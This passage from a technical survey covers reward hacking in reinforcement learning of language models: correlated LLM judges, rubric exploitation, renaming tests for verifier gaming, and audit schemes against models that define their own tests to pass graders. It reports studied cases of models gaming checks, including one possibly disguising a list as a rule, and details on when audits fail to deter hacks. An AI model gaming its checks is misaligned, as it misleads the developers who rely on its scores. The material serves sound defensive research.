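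On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the tasks. Models that shared a pretraining run were more likely to overrate the answers the other picked. Ensembles of separately pretrained models therefore worked better than ensembles from a single pretraining run, and both beat a single model.

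Combining the scores required a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how answers to the same prompt differ, so adding a constant to all its scores for that prompt doesn't change how well they fit the comparisons. If one model scores every answer three points higher than another does, the minimum of their scores will nearly always come from the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a training term that pulls the scores of each pair of answers towards a sum of zero.

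Every ensemble still rewarded some hacks. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. The ensemble members shared these errors, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to penalise. Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues also found the minimum worse than the other rules, so its success in the earlier experiment may not carry over to other data.

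### Judges from different companies

Developers now often combine language models from different companies, expecting more variety than random seeds provide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Labels from 100 people per question supplied the correct answers. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

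$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset $\bar{\phi}$ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The panel beat its best member on only one dataset, by 0.2 points, which was within noise. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came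 from different companies.

Many of these questions are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose. Ambiguity cannot explain the whole result, because the panel was also equivalent to only about two judges on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers with fixed labels.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are not more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

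The errors of small open-weight models were only weakly correlated with those of the frontier models, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but its majority vote was 91.5% accurate, against 93.3% for the three frontier models above. The mixed panel did best on a safety dataset where the frontier models were much less accurate. A weak judge may therefore add independence but not accuracy, so developers should measure both.

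Hossain and colleagues also found that when a small group of judges shared a particular error, the average correlation between judges could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. No single voting rule was best for every pattern of errors, so they recommend using a small set of trusted labels to choose one. These measurements all come from fixed collections of outputs, and the pattern of errors may change once a policy trains against the panel.

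### Choosing among outputs that already exist

Combining weak judges can work well when they only have to choose among finished answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system in which a language model writes many answers to a question and a weighted ensemble of reward models and language-model judges is used to pick one.

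Weaver weights verifiers according to their accuracy, which it estimates from how often pairs of verifiers agree and from labels for about 1% of the questions. If two verifiers err independently given whether an answer is correct, their agreement rate depends only on their accuracies and the share of answers that are correct. The labels supply that share, and the agreement rates of many pairs then provide enough equations to estimate the accuracies.

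For example, suppose that verifier A accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while B and C each accept 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If A accepts an answer, the odds that it is correct are multiplied by 9. Each rejection by B or C multiplies the odds by 2/3. Starting from even odds, if A accepts an answer and B and C reject it, the odds become 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the answer is correct, although the majority rejected it.

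The calculation overstates certainty if verifiers share errors. Adding an exact copy of A would raise the odds to 36 to 1, a probability of 97%, without any new evidence.

Despite this risk, Weaver beat an unweighted average by 17.1% and a majority vote by 13.5%. With answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it averaged 87.7% accuracy on reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same as OpenAI's more expensive o3-mini. Good weights help when verifiers vary widely in accuracy, even if some of their errors overlap.

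The model that writes Weaver's answers is not trained on the verifiers' scores, so it cannot learn to exploit errors they share. Picking the best of many samples still optimises against those scores, but training would go further by making the answers differ from those on which Weaver estimated each verifier's accuracy. If the model learned a trick that fooled several verifiers, they would agree more often, and re-estimating their accuracies on the assumption that their errors are independent could give them more weight. Gupta and Joshi found conflicting evidence on how well aggregation methods handle correlated language-model judges, and neither of the two studies they compare had tested its methods in reinforcement learning.

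### One judge with many questions

A developer can also split one broad question into several narrow ones and put them all to a single judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns each prompt into a checklist and rewards the share of items that a language-model judge marks as satisfied. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that meets two of the three requirements scores 2/3.

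If the judge's errors on $K$ items are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$. Correlated errors reduce this benefit. Averaging also brings back the trading problem, since an answer that breaks one of ten essential rules can still score 0.9.

On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check exactly, checklist training raised a model's score from 73.9% to 85.0%, while training on the program's own verdicts gave 88.9%. When asked about each requirement separately, the judge recognised 86% of those an answer had met, but when asked about whole answers, it accepted only 55% of the correct ones. It spotted failures about equally well in both cases. But a more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist judge that did worse than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies.

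Dash and colleagues also tested the most extreme form of shared error, in which the judge and the policy are the same model. Training against a fixed copy of the initial model produced no improvement. When training also updated the judge, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps, because the model learned to approve nearly everything it wrote. Adding labelled examples and a penalty for excessive approval prevented this fall, but the best version reached only 77.0%.

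Better checklists helped too. After 200 steps of training with the same judge, the model scored 84.0% with generated checklists and 86.6% with the true list of requirements. IFEval is an unusually favourable case because its instructions can be listed almost completely, whereas a good answer to a medical question has many requirements that are hard to list.

### Strong judges and incomplete rubrics

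The most detailed evidence on that harder case comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. A language-model judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

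Mahmoud and colleagues ran the training with two judges and compared both with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in the reward. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers compared the training judge's verdicts with the panel's unanimous verdicts.

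Their main measure, the *exploitation rate*, covers only criteria that the judge had just started to mark as met. It is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. The medical result recurred with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The strong judge's scores stayed close to the panel's.

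HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, gave similar results. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound requirement. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer implied but did not state, and in 29%, it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the right claim. Because their errors are so similar in kind, a panel of such judges might fail on similar answers, though similar proportions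 do not prove that the individual cases overlap.

They also tested a warning sign that uses no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write what the rubric requires. Within each run, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. It could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it cannot detect a requirement that the rubric omits, because it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric.

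The rubric's omissions were a serious problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the original medical model with answers from the model trained by the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

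The rubrics probably encouraged this by rewarding additions much more than they penalised mistakes. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of criteria for desired content that the answers satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The link to the rubrics' weighting is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics.

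The strong judge reduced the harm. Overall quality, judged without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 under the weak judge. But the original model still won most comparisons in all four runs. The HealthBench score rose under the strong judge, which is only partly reassuring. That benchmark comes from another source, but 76% of its weight also rewards including expected content, so it may share the omission that training exploited.

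Each configuration had only one training run, and the panel's opinions are not ground truth. In other work surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger reference judge used to evaluate them.

### Diversity of evidence

In the rubric study, replacing a weak judge model with a strong one barely changed the mix of errors. Removing the rubric while keeping the same three panel models reversed their preference. What a verifier is asked and shown can therefore matter more than which company trained it. Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately but from a common specification. Programs that faithfully implement the same specification will all lack any requirement it omits.

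A useful addition to an ensemble has to test something that the known hacks get wrong. A check for a bed catches the empty room, but another geometric check, such as one for furniture sticking through a wall, does not. For a coding task, running the program, reading its source and recording which files it opened can each expose faults that the other two miss. The Qwen Team's browser recordings similarly gave its web-page judge more evidence without adding another judge. Human acceptance can also be part of the ensemble if the reviewer looks at more than the automatic scores.

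Developers can measure what each check contributes by removing it and counting how many known hacks then pass the others. Suppose collision and reachability checks together accept 60 of 200 known hacks. If adding a wall check leaves the number at 60 and adding a check for a bed cuts it to 5, only the bed check adds protection against those hacks. Developers need to repeat the count with outputs from the current policy, because training will push the policy towards whatever the remaining five have in common.

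## Does drawing checks at random remove the gain from gaming them?

A trick that passes every check in an ensemble keeps earning rewards for as long as the checks stay the same. Developers can use randomness against it in two ways. *Random tests*, which include the randomised probes described earlier, draw new conditions for each output to make hacks fail. *Random audits* keep the existing check and send a random share of the outputs that pass it to a stronger one. Most hacks still pass under random audits, so the penalty for the few that are caught has to outweigh what the rest earn.

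### A random test with a guarantee

Random tests work best in arithmetic. Suppose a model has to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$, and returns a matrix $C$. Recomputing the product by the usual method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster test, which draws a vector $r$ of $n$ random zeros and ones and checks whether $A(Br) = Cr$. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, or 3 million instead of a billion when $n$ is 1,000.

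A correct $C$ always passes. If $C$ is wrong, the difference $D = AB - C$ has at least one entry $d_{ij}$ that isn't zero. The wrong product passes only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero, including

$$(Dr)_i = d_{ij}\,r_j + \sum_{k \ne j} d_{ik}\,r_k.$$

Suppose the program draws $r_j$ last. The sum on the right is then already fixed, and changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the total by $d_{ij}$. At most one of the two values can make the total zero, so a wrong product passes with probability at most one half. The probability that it passes with all of twenty independent vectors is at most $1/2^{20}$, less than one in a million.

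A fixed, known vector gives no such protection. If $r$ is always (1, 1), the test compares only the row sums. If the true product has rows (2, 3) and (4, 1), a matrix with rows (5, 0) and (5, 0) always passes. Drawing $r$ at random exposes this error half the time, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) reveal it while (0, 0) and (1, 1) do not. Using more fixed vectors doesn't solve the problem, because for any twenty known vectors and matrices larger than 20 × 20, some wrong product passes all twenty checks.

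### Errors that few draws expose

The guarantee holds only if the program draws the vector after the output is final and the policy cannot predict the vector. The policy must also be unable to resubmit until it gets a lucky draw. With one vector per attempt, a wrong product that passes half the time has a 99.9% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

The proof also relies on the fact that, for matrices, at least half of all possible vectors expose any given error. Most checks have no such guarantee. If a fraction $f$ of the possible draws expose an error, $k$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-f)^k$. Suppose a wardrobe cuts off a corner containing 2% of a room's free floor. A walk between two random points reveals the problem only if exactly one of them lies in that corner, which happens 3.9% of the time. Twenty random walks would all miss it 45% of the time. A program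 that fails on one input in a million would pass a thousand random tests 99.9% of the time. For errors like these, testing likely trouble spots, such as corners, works better than drawing evenly from all possible cases.

Nor can random draws supply a missing requirement, so an empty room would still pass.

### Renaming the objects

Random tests work against a hack when they change what the hack depends on. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a logic puzzle. A model receives descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to state a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The original verifier checks only whether the answer labels each train in the puzzle correctly, so an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name passes without stating a rule.

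To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues give every train and car a new name and check the same answer again. Colours and other attributes stay the same, so a rule about red cars still works, but a list fails because its names no longer occur. One renaming exposes every list of this kind, so the test doesn't depend on repeated draws. The new names must be unpredictable, though. If "train0" always became "t0", a model could list both names and pass both times.

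Each model answered 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. The table gives results for some of the models. Its middle columns cover the hardest tier, which has 250 puzzles.

| Model | General rule, hardest tier | List, hardest tier | Lists in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 0 |
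| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0 |

The original verifier counts lists as correct, so it would have scored GPT-5 nano at about 77% on the hardest puzzles and GPT-5 at about 50%. After the renaming, GPT-5 nano scores 3% and GPT-5 scores 50%. A gap in the check can therefore reverse the ranking of two models as well as inflate their scores.

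Some answers presented the list as a rule. GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, and then named the cars. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign of pressure to conceal the trick. But the model may just have been following the instruction to write a rule, and the researchers could not see its reasoning.

They conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the other models they tested produced a list. But two of the models known to have been trained this way, OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B, produced none either, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained. OLMo-3.1, which had longer reinforcement learning than OLMo-3, produced 13 lists. GPT-5 mini also produced more lists with more reasoning effort, although it produced many more genuine rules too.

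A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause, because its two runs differed only in the verifier. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original verifier and the other by the version with new names. The first copy's scores under the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. Its score under the original verifier then kept rising while its score under new names levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart out of a maximum of 10. The copy trained with new names showed almost no gap throughout. The experiment had only one run per condition and used one kind of puzzle.

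### When a random audit deters a hack

Many requirements have no cheap random test. A developer can still audit a share of the outputs with a strong check. Let $a$ be the reward for passing the cheap check, $b$ the reward for failing it, and $c$ the reward for a hack that an audit catches. If each passing output has a probability $p$ of being audited, a hack earns $(1-p)a + pc$ on average. This is less than an ordinary failure earns when

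$$p > \frac{a-b}{a-c}.$$

If a caught hack counts as a failure, then $c = b$ and the right-hand side is 1, so even auditing everything would only make a hack score the same as a failure. If $c = 2b - a$, a caught hack scores as far below a failure as a pass scores above it, and the audit rate has to exceed one half.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this second value, which it calls the *reflected penalty*, in two environments. In LeetCode, the model solves programming problems, and the grader runs a test function that the model's response can define. In Countdown-Code, the model writes an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and it can change the target in its own solution file.

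In LeetCode, $a$ is 3.5 and $b$ is 0.5, so the reflected penalty is −2.5. The budget allowed audits of 33% of passing responses. A hack then earns 0.67 × 3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5) = 1.52 on average, well above the 0.5 for a failure. By this calculation, deterring hacks at the same audit rate would require a penalty below −5.6.

If a model solves the problem with probability $s$, an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3s$ on average. Once $s$ is above 0.34, this exceeds the 1.52 that the model would average by defining its own tests and giving a wrong solution. But in LeetCode the model can try to solve the problem and define its own tests in the same response. The added tests raise the average reward from 0.5 to 1.52 when the solution is wrong, and they don't reduce the reward when it is right, because the strong check still accepts the response.

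### How groups change the calculation

The deterrence condition treats each reward separately, whereas GRPO scores every output relative to its group. Suppose $k$ of the $K$ responses in a group pass and the others all earn $b$. With the standard deviation that Li and colleagues use, each passing response gets the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

In a group of 16 responses, a hack gets an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one that passes, 1.68 if it is one of four, and 0.56 if it is one of twelve. If all sixteen pass, none is reinforced. A hack therefore gains most when few other responses in its group pass, and an audit has the most effect in those same groups.

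The effect of a penalty also depends on the group. In a group of four hacks and twelve failures, each hack has an advantage of +1.68 before an audit and each failure has −0.56. If the audit gives the hacks the same reward as the failures, all sixteen rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. The reflected penalty reverses the signs, so each hack gets −1.68 and each failure gets +0.56.

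A heavier penalty hardly changes this result, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows in proportion as a caught hack's reward falls. When an audit covers every hack in an all-hack group, almost any penalty below $b$ has the same effect as the reflected one. If the developer audits such groups at random, the average push towards hacks is $1 - 2p$ times what it would be without audits. The audit rate must therefore exceed one half to reverse the push, whatever the penalty, so a developer can't make up for a small audit budget by raising the penalty.

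Li and colleagues instead audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. Suppose three groups of 16 responses contain two hacks each, a fourth contains ten, and all other responses fail. The hacks' advantages add up to about 5.1 in each of the first three groups and 7.5 in the fourth, or 22.9 in total. Six audits cover the first three groups and reverse the sign of their hacks' advantages. The total becomes −15.4 + 7.5 = −7.9, which discourages hacking. Choosing groups at random, with the same penalty and the same average number of audits, leaves a quarter of 22.9 on average, or +5.7, which still encourages it.

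Auditing in this order provably minimises the total push towards hacks among designs that audit whole groups, depend only on the number of passes, and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that an audit becomes no more valuable as the number of passes rises, which held almost exactly in the samples checked.

### Random and targeted audits in training

Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on LeetCode for 40 steps, starting from a checkpoint at which 24% of its responses were already hacks. They used the strong check on every response to measure the results, but only the audited responses affected the reward. The table shows the last ten steps, with the range over three random seeds except in the last row, which reports a single run.

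| Audits | Hacks | Defined own tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first, 33% | 0–0.2% | 0.1–0.4% | 34–42% |
| Random groups, 33% | 36–52% | 84–95% | 33–43% |
| Random single responses, 33% | 46–56% | 91–93% | 29–40% |
| All passes, reflected penalty | 0% | 0–0.1% | 35–44% |
| All passes, counted as failures | 1–21% | 2–43% | 33–41% |
| None | 53% | 98% | 37% |

The first three rows have the same penalty and budget rule. Random audits reduced hacking little or not at all, while targeted audits removed it within about ten steps. Targeted audits also used the strong check about half as often, because the budget was a share of the passing responses and fewer responses passed once the hacks had gone.

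The share of correct responses hardly differed. The hacks had mostly replaced failures, so removing them made the model's scores accurate without improving its programming. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, a run with targeted audits solved 5.3 percentage points more unseen problems than one with random audits.

Most responses under random audits defined their own tests, including nearly all the correct ones. The correct responses earned the full reward, which reinforced the habit of defining tests along with the solution. On unseen problems, the models trained with random audits defined their own tests about equally often on the easiest third and the hardest third, but they hacked 1.9% of the time on the easiest and 31.8% on the hardest. The rate of successful hacks on easy problems would therefore have been a poor measure of what the models had learned.

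The same habit explains why full audits without an extra penalty were not enough. Counting a caught hack as a failure removes its advantage over other failures but doesn't discourage the trick when the solution happens to be right. Targeting the audits didn't help either without the extra penalty. When Li and colleagues audited eight groups per step and counted hacks as failures, late hacking was 46% if they chose the groups with the fewest passes and 42% if they chose groups at random. With the reflected penalty, auditing the groups with the fewest passes cut late hacking to 0.04%.

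### Small budgets and late starts

Targeted audits also fail if there are too few of them. Auditing 20% of passing responses still removed hacking in LeetCode, but auditing 10% left it at 40% and 45% in two runs. Raising the penalty to −11.5 at the 10% audit rate reduced hacking only temporarily. Hacking was at 2% midway through training, 10% by the end, and 45% soon after training resumed.

The results with the heavier penalty also conflicted most clearly with the simple deterrence account. Li and colleagues combined this penalty with a 40% random audit rate. A hack then earned 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × (−11.5) = −2.5 on average, far less than a failure earned, and the condition required an audit rate of only 20%. Yet auditing whole groups at random did not suppress hacking in either run. Auditing single responses at the same rate left late hacking 32 and 39 points lower, but fully suppressed it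 in only one of the two runs.

The difference again comes from normalisation. Whole-group audits leave hacks in the other 60% of groups with their full advantage. When a single audit catches one hack in a group, that hack's very low reward dominates the group's standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages of the uncaught hacks. This effect is weak with lighter penalties. At a penalty of −2.5 and a 33% audit rate, single audits were no better than group audits.

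Auditing the groups with the fewest passes also misses hacks in groups where most responses pass, and more groups become like this as hacking spreads. In the LeetCode runs where caught hacks only counted as failures, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%. In another pilot, Li and colleagues started auditing from step 120 of the unaudited run instead of step 80, with a 20% budget, and targeted audits left late hacking at 31%. The method probably works best when developers start auditing before the hack has become the model's usual answer.

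Li and colleagues could often tell in advance whether a design would work. They sampled about 1,000 prompts at the starting checkpoint and calculated whether the audits would leave a net push towards hacks or away from them. The direction of this push predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded the prediction beforehand. Its size was less informative. In the pilot from step 120, a rule that produced a stronger push away from hacks ended with more hacking, at 48%.

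### Scaling up the corrections

Random audits can suppress hacking if each one counts for more. When a developer audits only a share $p$ of the outputs, multiplying each correction by $1/p$ makes the average correction equal to that of a full audit. Statisticians call this *inverse-propensity weighting*. In Countdown-Code, where $a$ is 1.2, the reflected penalty is −0.8 and the audit rate is 28%, a caught hack receives

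$$1.2 + \frac{-0.8 - 1.2}{0.28} = -5.94.$$

For the averages to match, training must not normalise advantages by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight has four hacks and four honest failures, and the audit catches one hack. After normalisation, the caught hack gets an advantage of −2.42, while each uncaught hack gets +0.59 and each honest failure only +0.17. Without normalisation, the weighted audits brought hacking below 1% in all three runs, but in the single run with it, late hacking stayed at 19%.

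Another version avoids the problem by weighting the advantages instead of the rewards. It audits whole groups at random, calculates how a full audit would change each advantage, and applies that change multiplied by $1/p$. This reduced late hacking to between 0.4% and 2.2% in Countdown-Code. In LeetCode, with the same budget at which unweighted random audits had failed, it suppressed hacking in two of three runs and left 3.4% in the third. In one run it also worked with a 10% budget, at which targeted audits with the ordinary reflected penalty failed.

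In Countdown-Code, weighted audits led to lower accuracy on unseen problems than targeted audits did, by 6 to 12 points when they checked single responses and 8 to 11.5 points when they checked groups. A full audit has the same average update as the weighted audits but stayed within about two points of the targeted method, so the loss must come from the way the weighted audits sample that update. They replace many small corrections with a few large ones, which adds noise. The targeted method gives a biased but much less noisy estimate of the full audit's update, and it used only 28% as many strong checks as the full audit.

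Combining targeting with randomness recovered most of the loss. In one run, Li and colleagues audited groups with few passes more often, but gave every group at least a 10% chance of being audited and weighted each correction accordingly. Accuracy on unseen problems was 6.8 points higher than with uniform random audits and about a point lower than with the targeted method. The combination might also handle hacks in groups where most responses pass better than targeting alone, since it never stops auditing those groups, but it has not yet been tested with a late start.

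### Correcting the update directly

Moya and colleagues, whose analysis of the hacked share led them to audits, leave the rewards unchanged and correct the training update itself. Let $g$ be the direction in which the model's parameters would move to raise the acceptance rate fastest, and $h$ the direction that would raise the probability of hacks fastest. Subtracting a multiple of $h$ from the update makes hacks less likely. It can also make correct outputs less likely, because the two share parameters. Their *projected audit correction* therefore removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$:

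$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. It is perpendicular to $g$, so for a small step the correction doesn't affect how fast acceptance grows. If the verifier accepts every correct output, any reduction in hacks from the correction must therefore raise correctness by the same amount.

With $h_\perp$ for the part of $h$ that remains, the probability of hacks falls when

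$$\lambda\,\lVert h_\perp\rVert^2 > h \cdot g.$$

The left side is the strength of the correction, and the right side is how strongly ordinary training favours hacks. The correction therefore becomes weak when $g$ and $h$ point in nearly the same direction. This is likely once most accepted outputs are hacks, because making acceptance more likely then mostly means making hacks more likely.

The audits provide the estimate of $h$. Each accepted output is equally likely to be audited, and each hack found is weighted by the inverse of that probability. The audits don't need to cover every hack, as long as the ones they find point in roughly the same direction as the rest. In simulations that audited a fixed set of outputs, covering a small fraction of the hacks left many of the others in place, while wider coverage reduced the total to near zero.

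Moya and colleagues also applied the correction to their small language model on the digit-replacement task. Before reinforcement learning, 30.5% of its test answers were correct and 39.1% were hacks. After 20 rounds, averaged over five seeds, the results were:

| Training | Share audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
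| Projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

At the 25% rate, the projected version used an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 when it audited everything. Random selection worked here at a lower rate than the one that failed in LeetCode. The weighting is one likely reason. Another is that Moya and colleagues scaled each correction to be at least as large as the ordinary training step, so the push towards hacks could not outweigh it. The task was also easy to learn once copying the hint stopped earning reward.

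The projection sped up learning but made no difference to the final result. With full audits, the projected version reached 85% correct on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 66% without the projection. After ten rounds, it reached 98%, compared with 90%.

The method did much worse when Li and colleagues adapted it to Countdown-Code. Hacks rose to 65% of responses with the projection and ended at 15% without it. The original version had collapsed the model within one step, so the researchers changed how it measured directions, and they tested the result in only one run. They point out that the correction leaves the partial check's reward in place, so every ordinary update still reinforces hacks. Because there were many hacks at the start, the projection may also have removed much of the useful correction. A better-tuned version might still work, but without one, the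 success on digit sequences may not carry over to larger models.

### When the strong check makes mistakes

Audits can only discourage hacks that the strong check recognises. If it misses a share $m$ of a certain kind of hack, the chance of catching one falls from $p$ to $p(1-m)$, and the deterrence condition becomes

$$p > \frac{a-b}{(a-c)(1-m)}.$$

Under the reflected penalty, if the strong check misses half of these hacks, their average reward is no lower than a failure's, even when every output is audited. If the strong check misses all of them, no audit rate or penalty will help. Training would then suppress the hacks that audits catch and let the ones they miss spread.

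Mistaken penalties also matter, especially when they are large. Suppose the strong check wrongly fails 5% of correct responses. In LeetCode, auditing half of the responses with the reflected penalty would then lower a correct response's score by an average of 0.5 × 0.05 × 6 = 0.15 points. A penalty of −11.5 would increase that average loss to 0.375 points.

Li and colleagues assume that the strong check is reliable and that its errors do not depend on the policy. They warn that a policy would move towards any blind spots in the check. In their experiments, as in the one by Moya and colleagues, the strong check was a program that could be run on every response. An interior designer reviewing bedrooms would cost far more and would sometimes miss problems.

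## How long does a held-out check stay informative?

Unlike random tests and audits, a held-out check is not supposed to affect the reward. But developers call a test "hidden" in three different situations.

*Hidden reward tests* determine the model's reward, but the model cannot read them. *Selection tests* do not affect the reward, but developers use the results to choose a checkpoint, a training setting or one of several finished models. *Final tests* measure a model once, after all the choices are made. Only final tests are fully held out, because training optimises the model against hidden reward tests, and developers optimise against selection tests when they pick the highest scorer from many candidates.

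### What a score gives away

Suppose a hidden test has 100 true-or-false questions and returns only the total score. A program submits a set of answers, then changes one answer and submits again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the program can work out all 100 answers in 101 submissions without seeing the answer key.

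Reinforcement learning is less systematic, but it gets a lot of feedback. A run with one group of eight outputs per step receives 3,200 verdicts in 400 steps.

Using a held-out check to select models leaks less information about it than training against it, because a developer makes far fewer choices than a training run makes updates. Selection can still make a score misleading. If a thousand candidate models each have a 50% chance of success on any item, and all are scored on the same 100 hidden items, their scores will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of a thousand such scores is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer will get about 66%. On new items it would get about 50%.

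| Candidates | Best score on 100 items | Best score on 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 100 | 62% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 74% | 58% |

With $k$ candidates and $n$ items, the average inflation is at most $\sqrt{\ln k / 2n}$. This bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, and using ten times as many items cuts it by about two thirds. This is regressional Goodhart again, so if the candidates differ in ability, the winner will usually still be one of the better ones.

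### When each question depends on the last answer

The table covers the case where the developer fixes all the candidates before seeing any scores. In practice developers look at a result, change something and test again. Statisticians call this *adaptive* reuse, and it can make a held-out set uninformative much sooner.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. An imaginary analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then let the 500 best attributes vote on the label. This classifier scored over 63%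 on both the training set and the held-out set.

The size of the error follows from the selection rule. About 5% of the attributes, or roughly 500, pass both conditions by chance. Their average correlation with the label in the held-out set is about 0.015. One such attribute is almost useless alone, but the sum of 500 votes is shifted toward the correct label by about 0.34 standard deviations, so it has the right sign 63% of the time. Picking the best of 10,000 unrelated classifiers on the same held-out set would have inflated the score by only about 2 points. The analyst gained 13 points because the final classifier combined all the selected chance correlations in the held-out data.

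A developer who keeps every training change that raises the held-out score is doing much the same thing as training on the check. How informative the check remains therefore depends less on its age than on how many decisions it has influenced.

### The reusable holdout

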